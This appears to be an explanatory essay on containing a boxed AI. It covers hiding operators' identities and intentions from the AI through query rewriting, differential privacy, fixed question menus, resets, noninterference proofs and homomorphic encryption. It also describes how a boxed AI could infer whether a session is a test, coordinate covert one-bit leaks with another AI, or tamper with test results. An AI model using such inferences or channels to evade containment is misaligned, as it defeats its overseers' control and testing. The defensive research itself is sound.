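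Staab and colleagues mostly removed content and did not try to hide pure style. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tried to hide the style itself. They had a small language model read five samples of a person's writing and describe the typical sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote the person's other texts to avoid those habits. A program trained to recognise ten bloggers scored 66 out of 100 on their original posts, 37 after ordinary paraphrasing and 26 after this rewriting. Simply asking for a neutral style lowered the score to 24, with slightly more damage to the meaning, so a gatekeeper may not need to supply any samples.

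An attacker who expects rewriting can recover some of this loss. On a set of online reviews, rewriting reduced the program's score from 77 to 21, but the score rose to 35 when Khan and colleagues retrained the program on rewritten texts. Their attackers were also small programs, and a frontier model is harder to fool. Claude could still name some authors after Gemini had rewritten their texts to hide their style.

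Rewriting each text separately can leave habits that show up only across many texts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) tested whether an attacker could match two sets of rewritten texts by the same person, among 250 people. With one Reddit post in each set, rewritten by the paper's best method, the attacker's top eight matches included the right person 2.9% of the time, no better than chance. With 16 blog posts in each set, this rose to 61%, even though the method was designed to prevent such matches. Two earlier methods did worse, at 84% and 94%. A boxed AI that saw many cleaned questions together might likewise notice that the same person wrote them.

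The rewriting model reads the uncleaned query, so people have to trust it or put it in its own box. It doesn't have to be the most capable model. In tests by Staab and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B, which people can run on their own hardware, did nearly as well as GPT-4. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that a newer method keeps 6.4 percentage points more of the text's useful details than an earlier rewriting method, with similar protection against AI agents that search the web.

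### Rewriting with differential privacy

All of these results depend on who is trying to identify the writer, and a more capable AI might find clues that GPT-4 missed. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds against any reader. It requires the rewriter to work partly at random, and it limits how much the original text can affect the result. A rewriter M is ε-differentially private if, for any two originals x and x′ and any output y,

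P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) = y]

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. If it is zero, every original produces the same mix of outputs, so the output reveals nothing about which original it came from. Otherwise, seeing the output can change the odds between any two originals by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.44 × ε bits of evidence. A budget of 1 allows about 1.4 bits, while a budget of 25 allows about 36, more than enough to single out one person among everyone alive. The actual leak may be far smaller, but with a budget that large the guarantee does not rule out identification.

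The definition doesn't distinguish style from content. The two originals could be Ada's question and a colleague's wording of it, or Ada's question and a request for a pancake recipe. If the budget is small, both originals must produce nearly the same mix of outputs, so in the second case the AI can't tell whether to do a calculation or give a recipe.

Khan and colleagues tested a method in which a language model paraphrases a text, choosing its words more randomly when the privacy budget, ε, is lower. At ε = 25, the program that recognised bloggers scored only 7, compared with 66 on the original posts, but the perplexity of the text rose from 41 to 8,770, which made it practically unreadable. At ε = 100, the text was less garbled, but the program still scored 58. One rewrite at that setting reduced a blogger's post to a single sentence asking for new blog designs.

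Xin and colleagues instead used differential privacy to train a model on a whole set of patient descriptions, limiting how much any one description could affect it, and then had the model write new ones. Even with a very loose privacy budget of 1,024, an attacker could recover only 10% of the original information. But using the new descriptions lowered the share of exam questions answered correctly to 42%, from 44% with no description at all. This approach wouldn't suit a gatekeeper anyway, because Ada needs an answer about her own bridge, not a similar one.

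*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a method that works on a single query by randomising its text one character at a time. Each character stays the same with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), where k is the number of possible characters, and otherwise changes to one of the others at random. A language model can then restore most of the common words from context, but it restores rare ones, such as names, less reliably.

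Suppose there are 38 possible characters (letters, digits, a space and a question mark) and the budget is 5 per character. About one character in five will change, and Ada's corrected question might come out as "Wiml t7e dezk stiql carrb 90 tonnws if wp lha5e oud the sxcond girvor?" A good language model would probably reconstruct this as "Will the deck still carry 90 tonnes if we leave out the second girder?" That recovers Ada's phrasing exactly but gets the load wrong, which is the opposite of what she wanted. The guarantee is also weak, because the budgets for the 70 characters add up to 350.

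### The rewriting model's signature

A rewritten text can contain traces of both the original writer and the rewriter. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers from their five chatbots, and a program still identified the original chatbot 91.4% of the time. It was right 91.8% of the time when the answers were translated into Chinese instead, and 58.1% of the time even when they were summarized in one paragraph. The chatbots evidently differ in what they mention as well as in their wording.

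These figures are much higher than the 53.1% that Joss Armstrong found after paraphrasing, probably because Sun and colleagues trained their program on paraphrased answers, while he trained his only on original passages. When he trained another program on examples of the rewriting methods, it was right at least 99.3% of the time. So it matters a lot whether a boxed AI has already seen the rewriter's work labelled with the original writers. If it had seen enough pairs of original and rewritten questions, it might even learn to undo the rewriting, as the model in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion* (2024) was trained to do. Designers should therefore keep such pairs out of the box.

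The rewriter also adds its own style. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) reports that language models make the texts they paraphrase more like their own writing, so software often attributes the result to them. A cleaned query can therefore reveal that it has been rewritten. In Armstrong's experiment, a program could distinguish machine text from human text almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting tested. But all the rewritten passages were originally machine-written summaries, while the human texts were extracts from company filings. A short human question rewritten by a model would be harder to spot.

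If all eight people with access to the box use the same rewriter, its signature doesn't help the AI tell them apart. The AI may still infer from it that people are hiding something. The worst mistake would be to clean the test questions but send the real ones as typed. An AI that recognised the signature would then know which questions were tests. Designers can avoid this by cleaning both in the same way.

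The rewriter's signature is also less suspicious than it would have been a few years ago, because many people now use AI to write. It might help to choose a rewriter released after the boxed AI's training data ends. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's Behind the Text?* that existing methods for identifying which model wrote a text often do much worse with newer models and unfamiliar subjects.

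### Traces without meaning

Cleaning software looks for words and phrases that reveal something, but a text can also carry information in patterns that mean nothing to a reader. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune another model, the student, on the numbers. Nothing in the numbers refers to cats, so a filter for mentions of cats would remove nothing, but the student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too.

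The main limit is that the teacher and the student must share a base model, meaning both started from the same trained weights. Learning to produce the teacher's numbers then tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, and the student picks up the obsession as well. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5, a small open model, and other researchers later found it in Google's Gemma 3. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests that the effect may also depend on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

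The experiment is only an analogy for a gatekeeper's queries. Ada shares no weights with the AI, so her questions can't affect it the way a teacher's numbers affect a student. The student also changed because researchers trained it on the numbers, whereas a boxed AI only reads its queries. The experiment doesn't show that a model could tell from reading a list of numbers that the writer liked cats. It does suggest that designers shouldn't use a copy of the boxed AI to rewrite queries and then train the boxed AI on the rewritten versions.

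### The question itself

Even a perfect rewriter has to leave in the information the AI needs to answer the query. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, tested which private details an AI needs. They took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements, removed one statement at a time, and had another model score the answers. When people wanted a specific task done, removing health information made the answers slightly better, by 0.19 points on that model's scale, while removing information about the people involved made them 14.25 points worse.

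Giving the AI a false detail can be worse than leaving the detail out. On the same kind of task, giving it false health information lowered the score by 14 points more than giving it none, because the AI worked from a false premise.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model that runs on the user's own computer, removes sensitive details from prompts, and puts them back into the answer. Even when they set it to favour privacy, about 40% of the sensitive statements stayed in the prompts. Ada could use this method to hide the name of Mill Lane, since the AI doesn't need to know what the bridge is called.

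The load is harder to hide. If Ada writes 60 tonnes instead of 40, she gets an answer about 60 tonnes. She could keep the load from the AI by asking for the greatest load the deck would carry without the second girder, then comparing the answer with 40 tonnes herself. But the AI would still need the span and the dimensions of the steel, and it would learn that somebody was thinking of leaving out a girder.

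## What limits on information flow can be proved

Tests of a cleaning method show only how well it works against the readers researchers tried, and a more capable AI might learn more from the same text. A proof can cover every possible reader. Differential privacy offers one such guarantee, but making it strong enough to protect the writer of a single question would garble the text. Designers can get a more useful guarantee by restricting how people choose their questions.

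### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, define noninterference, which holds between two groups of users when nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Their definition compares two histories of the same system. In one, everybody enters commands as usual. The other leaves out every command from the group whose activity has to stay hidden. If G is that group and u is somebody who must learn nothing about it, the condition is

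view(u, w) = view(u, w without G)

for every possible sequence of commands w. Here view(u, w) is what the system shows u after the commands in w.

For example, Ada might keep a diary on the computer that runs a boxed AI. If the AI's view is the same whether or not she writes in it, the AI can't learn anything about the diary, however intelligent it is.

Gatekeepers can't satisfy this condition, because leaving out all their commands would also leave out their questions. Goguen and Meseguer therefore allow weaker policies that let one group affect another only through listed commands. For a box, the only listed command would be submitting a question. Nothing else the gatekeepers did, such as opening a file or logging in, could change what the AI saw.

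There are infinitely many sequences of commands, so nobody can check them all. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains how to prove the property by checking single commands. You sort the machine's states into groups that look the same to the AI. Any two states in a group must give the AI the same output, and must still look the same to it after any one command. A hidden command must also leave the AI's view unchanged. If every command meets these conditions, the property holds for sequences of any length.

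Even experts have made mistakes in this work. Rushby notes that Goguen and Meseguer's original treatment of information that may pass only through an approved intermediary was incorrect, as they later recognised. He argues that a later theorem by two other researchers was also wrong, and he checked the proof of his own version by computer.

Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach doesn't cover someone who uses logic or statistics to infer forbidden information from information they were allowed to have. This is almost exactly the objection from the query, since the gatekeeper wants the AI to have the question and the AI infers the rest. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, points out that the approach also assumes the system contains no sensitive information at the start. A language model trained on web text may violate that assumption, especially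 if the gatekeepers have posted online.

### When a query leaks nothing

Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, describes noninterference in terms of probability, as a requirement that what an observer sees be independent of the secret. If W is the secret and Q is the query, this means

P(Q = q | W = w) = P(Q = q)

for every query q and every possible value w of the secret. Knowing the secret would then be no help in predicting the query, and seeing the query would be no help in guessing the secret.

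Mutual information is zero in exactly this case. It is the average, over all combinations of w and q, of

log₂ [P(w, q) / (P(w) × P(q))]

If W and Q are independent, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0. Otherwise, some logarithms may be negative, but the average is above zero. Boreale and Pampaloni show in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* that independence also means zero leakage under many other measures of uncertainty, such as the chance of guessing wrong.

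Removing suspicious words from a query may not make it safe in this sense, and may not be necessary. Suppose half of all sessions are tests, and gatekeepers ask about girders in 40% of tests but only 20% of real sessions. A question about girders then doubles the odds that the session is a test, however they word it. On average, whether they ask about girders gives the AI about 0.035 bits of information about whether the session is a test. If they asked about girders in 30% of both kinds of session, this would leak nothing. Even a name can be harmless. If all eight people with access sign their queries "Ada", the signature doesn't help the AI tell which of them is typing.

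### The data-processing inequality

Nobody can learn more about a secret from a processed version of some data than from the data itself. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. If the secret W influences an operator's choice C, and the query Q depends on the secret only through that choice, then

I(W;Q) ≤ I(W;C)

The proof is short. The information that C and Q together carry about W splits up in either order:

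I(W;C) + I(W;Q|C) = I(W;Q) + I(W;C|Q)

The query adds no information about the secret for anyone who already knows the choice, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(W;Q) can't be larger than I(W;C).

The AI's guess about the operator is computed from the query, so the same limit applies however intelligent the AI is. If the AI knows things about people from its training, these may help it interpret the choice, and the designers then have to calculate I(W;C) for a reader with that knowledge.

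The inequality offers little protection when a second model rewrites free text, because the original text is full of clues, which makes the limit high. It is more useful if the operator never writes anything.

### Choosing from a fixed menu

Designers could have someone write 1,024 questions in advance and let operators choose only a number from 1 to 1,024. A simple program would then send the AI the matching question. The text would carry none of the operator's typing habits, such as putting two spaces after a full stop, and its wording would reveal nothing about the operator beyond which question they chose.

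A query chosen from 1,024 options carries at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, while a 500-character query takes 4,000 bits to store. At 10 bits each, 100 queries carry at most 1,000 bits. Restricting queries this way is like a low-bandwidth oracle in reverse, since it limits what people can tell the AI.

The time at which a question arrives can also leak information. If operators may send a question at any minute of the day and the AI has a clock, the time could carry up to log₂ 1,440, or about 10.5 bits, which is more than the question itself carries. To prevent this, the program could send one question at noon every day, using a default question if nobody had picked one.

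A fixed schedule can bring the leak to zero. The program could go through the menu in order, one question an hour, and finish in about 43 days. Operators would read only the answers they needed. The order wouldn't depend on who was on duty, what they wanted to know or what had happened outside, so for all of those secrets I(W;C) and I(W;Q) would be zero. A random order would work equally well. But if the operators needed only ten of the answers, about 99% of the AI's work would be wasted.

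### How much protection ten bits gives

The limit of 10 bits per choice is a worst case. Operators don't use their choices to send coded messages, so the real leak would usually be much smaller. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which four choices from the menu carry 40 bits, more than the 33 needed to single out anyone alive.

Smith suggests measuring the chance that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try, which he calls the secret's vulnerability. Seeing one of n possible messages can multiply this chance by at most n, because the observer makes one guess for each possible message, and each guess adds at most the original chance to the total chance of success. The table applies this to a stranger whom the AI initially considers equally likely to be any of eight billion people.

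| Menu choices the AI has seen | Upper limit on its chance of naming the operator |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 7.8 million |
| 2 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 3 | 1 in 7.5 |
| 4 | None |

If the AI knows that the operator is one of eight people, a single choice from the menu can remove the limit. With a menu of two questions, one choice could raise the AI's chance of guessing the operator from 1 in 8 to at most 1 in 4.

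Smith prefers vulnerability to mutual information because an average can conceal a serious leak, as it did with Ada's double spaces. He compares two programs that handle a secret number, here one of 32 bits, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. An all-or-nothing program reveals the entire number if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise reveals only that they are not all zero. It leaks about 4.2 bits on average. A partial program always reveals just the last five bits, so its average leak is higher, at 5 bits, even though it never reveals the entire number.

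Measured by mutual information, the partial program leaks more. But the all-or-nothing program reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the partial program's output has only a 1 in 134 million chance of guessing the rest.

### What a menu still gives away

The AI can draw conclusions about whoever writes the menu. At 14 words per question, 1,024 questions come to about 14,000 words, more than a hundred times as many as Claude needed to identify Kelsey Piper. A menu that uses "tonnes" throughout suggests a British author, and one with 900 questions about bridges suggests that engineers run the box. To limit this, the designers could have the menu written by people who will never operate the box, or copy the questions from a published textbook, which would mainly reveal which textbook they used.

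Follow-up questions are another difficulty. An engineer who learns that a deck won't hold will want to know why, and that question may not be on the menu. If it is, the engineer's choice reveals something to the AI about the previous answer and what the engineer made of it. The zero-leak schedule doesn't allow follow-up questions, because the next question must not depend on anything that happens.

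It is also hard to hide what the operators want to know, since they choose questions to learn it. If W is the thing they want to know and they always pick the question about it, then I(W;C) equals the full entropy of the choice. A menu can therefore hide who is asking much better than what they are interested in. Smith describes the same conflict outside AI. Election officials must publish a tally that depends on secret votes, and a program that rejects a wrong password reveals that the password is something else. The schedule avoids the conflict only because the AI answers many questions that nobody needed to ask.

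### How leaks add up over many queries

The total leak over k queries is

I(W; Q₁, …, Qₖ) = I(W;Q₁) + I(W;Q₂|Q₁) + … + I(W;Qₖ|Q₁, …, Qₖ₋₁)

Each term counts only new information, as with a query's content, style and circumstances. The menu limits each term to at most 10 bits, and the total still can't exceed the entropy of the secret.

Resetting the AI after every answer prevents any one copy from collecting all of this. Each new copy sees only one choice from the menu and so can learn at most 10 bits, even if the operator made that choice because of an earlier answer. This limit doesn't hold if the operator can enter free text, because pasting yesterday's conversation into today's query gives the new copy everything the old one saw. Developers can cause the same problem by training the AI on its own logs.

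The computer may also keep traces of earlier sessions. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, argue that a boxed AI should not be able to read deleted files from unused disk space or store anything that lasts from one test to the next. Developers should be able to restore the hardware to its original condition, so the AI must not be able to rewrite firmware, the software built into hardware components. Experiments running at the same time must also be unable to signal each other.

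Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, think responsible developers would be willing to stop an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. They class this as medium containment, which adds only a modest burden. Heavy containment, such as restricting the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, would make it much less useful, and developers in a race would probably refuse it.

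An AI that can ask questions can influence what it learns. Boreale and Pampaloni study an attacker who repeatedly questions a system that holds a secret. The attacker either follows a list fixed in advance or chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Choosing each question in turn is faster, but some fixed list, at most n times as long, reveals just as much, where n is the number of different questions available. With five possible clarifying questions, for example, an AI that chose ten based on earlier answers would learn no more than it could from a suitable fixed list of 50.

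Making the AI follow a list therefore slows it down without reducing what it can eventually learn. What it can learn depends on whether different secrets produce different patterns of answers. If Ada and a colleague were equally likely to give any particular answer to each permitted question, the AI could never tell them apart by asking.

### Limiting the number of uses

Designers can also limit how many times anyone uses the AI. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, points out that people may need only a limited number of answers from a very capable oracle. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a tragic error, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is

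(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

For 100 uses it is 99%, and for 10,000 uses it is 37%. Turchin would leave most work to less capable systems. For example, people might use the powerful AI just once, to write a narrower program that searches for life-extending drugs.

It would be hard to show that the risk was really 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that it was no higher, testers would need about 30,000 uses without an error, 30 times as many as they planned to make. The calculation also assumes that every use is equally risky. If the AI learns more about its gatekeepers each time, later uses may be more dangerous than earlier ones, so a limit on uses works best combined with resets. Turchin thinks many independent safeguards together would have a fairly good chance of holding a human-level AI, but he doesn't expect them to hold a superintelligence.

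### Encrypting the AI

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes a way to control what leaves the box, including through covert channels. Even an AI with no screen affects its surroundings through the heat and radiation its computer gives off. Christiano would run the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

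A toy example shows how this is possible. Ada wants a stranger to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. She adds a secret 50 to the 3 and a secret 20 to the 4, and gives the stranger 53 and 24. The stranger returns 77, and Ada subtracts 70 to get 7. Fully homomorphic encryption does this for any calculation. The cryptographer Craig Gentry had recently shown that it was possible, assuming that a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is too hard for computers to solve in a reasonable time.

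In Christiano's scheme, people encrypt the AI's program and data, and a computer runs the program without being able to read them. The AI's answer is also encrypted. People then destroy the AI and run a checking program on the answer while it is still encrypted. They decrypt a single bit, which shows whether the answer passed, and decrypt the answer only if it did.

Christiano argues that an encrypted AI can't affect the outside world in any detectable way merely by running. If it could, an observer could tell it from an encrypted harmless program, and that would mean breaking the encryption. The argument holds for an AI of any intelligence, provided the lattice problem is as hard as assumed.

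But the encryption hides the AI's computation only from the computer that runs it and from anyone watching that computer. The AI still reads the question and draws the same conclusions about the writer as it would without encryption. Christiano wasn't trying to prevent this, and would let the AI have any information about the world.

The scheme does restrict how the AI can act on its conclusions. If a problem has only one correct answer, the AI can only give it or withhold it. If several answers would pass the check, the AI can influence people by choosing among them, as it could with the free choices in a long proof.

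Christiano's readers raised practical problems. One quoted a 2012 article reporting that encryption could turn a single bit into thousands or even millions. Another mentioned timing attacks, in which a sound encryption method leaks information through how long its steps take. Christiano accepts that the key might leak through radiation, and suggests using a quantum computer for the calculations that involve the key, or even shredding it. He also agrees that writing a program to certify an AI as friendly, the check he originally had in mind, would probably be extremely difficult.

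A later LessWrong post, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, aims for a more ambitious guarantee. Perfect secrecy means that the encrypted text is independent of what it encodes, so an observer couldn't read it even with unlimited computing power. A query must meet the same condition to leak nothing, but the box would apply it to what observers can learn about the AI's computation.

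### Why there is no general test for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) appears to prove that boxing must fail. It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input.

No test can always determine whether running a given program would hurt people. If one existed, then for any program T, we could write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful. The new program would be harmful exactly when T stops, so we could use the harm test to determine whether any given program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible.

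The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. To meet this definition in general, the strategy must sort every possible program correctly. People who run a box can be more cautious and block any program they can't judge, though this will also block some harmless ones. They can also stop every program after a million steps. They can easily find out whether a program finishes within that limit by running it.

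The proof also depends on isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues treat running T as harmless because T can't reach the outside world. The harm comes from a separate command that they assume the superintelligence can carry out, and a box is meant to take such commands away.

People can often settle particular cases of a problem that no program can solve in general. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, which are simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. In 2021, one five-state machine was known to stop after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether another could run longer and still stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none can.

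Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of programs, such as train schedulers. They don't think this would work for a superintelligence, which would need broad information about the world to solve problems such as poverty or climate change. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could prove such an AI harmless. But a noninterference proof is about the box and doesn't require predicting what the AI will do. With Rushby's method, designers can consider every command the AI might give and show that none affects what people outside can see.

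The result means that no test for harm can be right about every possible AI, so people who hope to test an AI and then release it have to accept some chance of error.

### When a small leak does a lot of harm

Even a correct proof that only a few bits can leak may not prevent much harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) returns to Lampson's example of a customer whose data might leak from a service to the service's owner. The customer can limit the leak to the capacity of the covert channel multiplied by the number of messages. An ordinary program would have no particular reason to leak the most damaging part of the data, but a strategic AI could work out which part that was. It might need only one bit to reveal, for example, whether somebody was likely to default on a loan.

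The owner's AI would also have to know what the bit meant. Schroeder de Witt argues that the two AIs could settle this through shared knowledge, without exchanging any messages about it. Similarly, two friends who agreed to meet in Paris but forgot to say where might both go to the Eiffel Tower. If one fact is obviously the most important, neither AI needs to use any of the channel to say which fact the bit is about.

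A limit on leakage limits harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two sides share too little knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the channel carries less information than the entropy of the most harmful fact available.

If 99% of a boxed AI's sessions are tests, the entropy of whether a session is real is only about 0.08 bits. To meet the last condition for that fact, designers would need to keep the leak below 0.08 bits per session, but a single choice from the menu can carry 10 bits.

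Schroeder de Witt is concerned with information that an AI sends to a partner. A small leak to the AI is less dangerous, because gatekeepers leak information only by accident. But if they choose different questions for tests than for real use, they may accidentally reveal the one fact the AI needs, which is whether it is being tested. The safest solution is to choose the questions independently of whether the session is a test.

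Schroeder de Witt's case rests mainly on reasoning. He cites evidence that language models are good at settling on the same convention, but only preliminary evidence that they can build secure covert channels. He also acknowledges that researchers can already measure a leak by its value to an attacker. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, 2013) presents one way to do this.

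With such a measure, designers could give a high value to a correct guess that a session was real, and no value to a guess about the operator's spelling. But they would have to decide in advance which facts mattered, and a strategic AI might find a use for one they had overlooked.

### What the proofs take for granted

A proof applies to a description of a system, and the real system may not match it. Goguen and Meseguer point out that after proving a design secure, somebody still has to show that the code follows the design. They don't try to describe information that reaches users from outside the system. If a gatekeeper uses the menu but leaves her notes in a folder the AI can read, the limit calculated for the menu no longer covers everything the AI can learn.

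Software for isolating programs has often had serious flaws. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major isolation product they looked at had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years. New discoveries were frequent enough to suggest that many more flaws remained. They thought people could probably fix the flaws that were easy enough for humans to find, but they saw no reason to believe that any of these products would ever withstand an AI smarter than humans.

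Hardware can also fail, and correct software is no protection if the machine executes it incorrectly. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues mention an attack in which code running inside a JavaScript interpreter corrupted a computer's memory through a hardware fault. They also warn about graphics processors, which AI systems use heavily. These share memory with the host computer but lack some of the protections that ordinary processors have.

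An airgap removes the most obvious way out, but it doesn't stop an AI from tampering with test results or with the hardware it runs on. People also have to make sure the airgap is there, which they failed to do in Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

Babcock and colleagues recommend several barriers of different kinds, with alarms that give developers time to shut the AI down after it breaks through one. If three barriers each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail only 1 time in 1,000. But an AI skilled enough to break one barrier is probably better than average at breaking the others, so the true risk would be higher.

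Since designers can rarely remove every covert channel, they have to decide how much leakage to accept. In its 1985 criteria for secure computers, the "Orange Book", the US Department of Defense considered a covert channel of more than 100 bits per second fast, and one of less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to record the use of channels faster than one bit every ten seconds.

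These figures are reasonable for preventing the theft of long documents. At 1 bit per second, a 1,000-word document would take more than 13 hours to leak. But 33 seconds would be enough to identify a stranger, and one second to tell an AI whether it was being tested.
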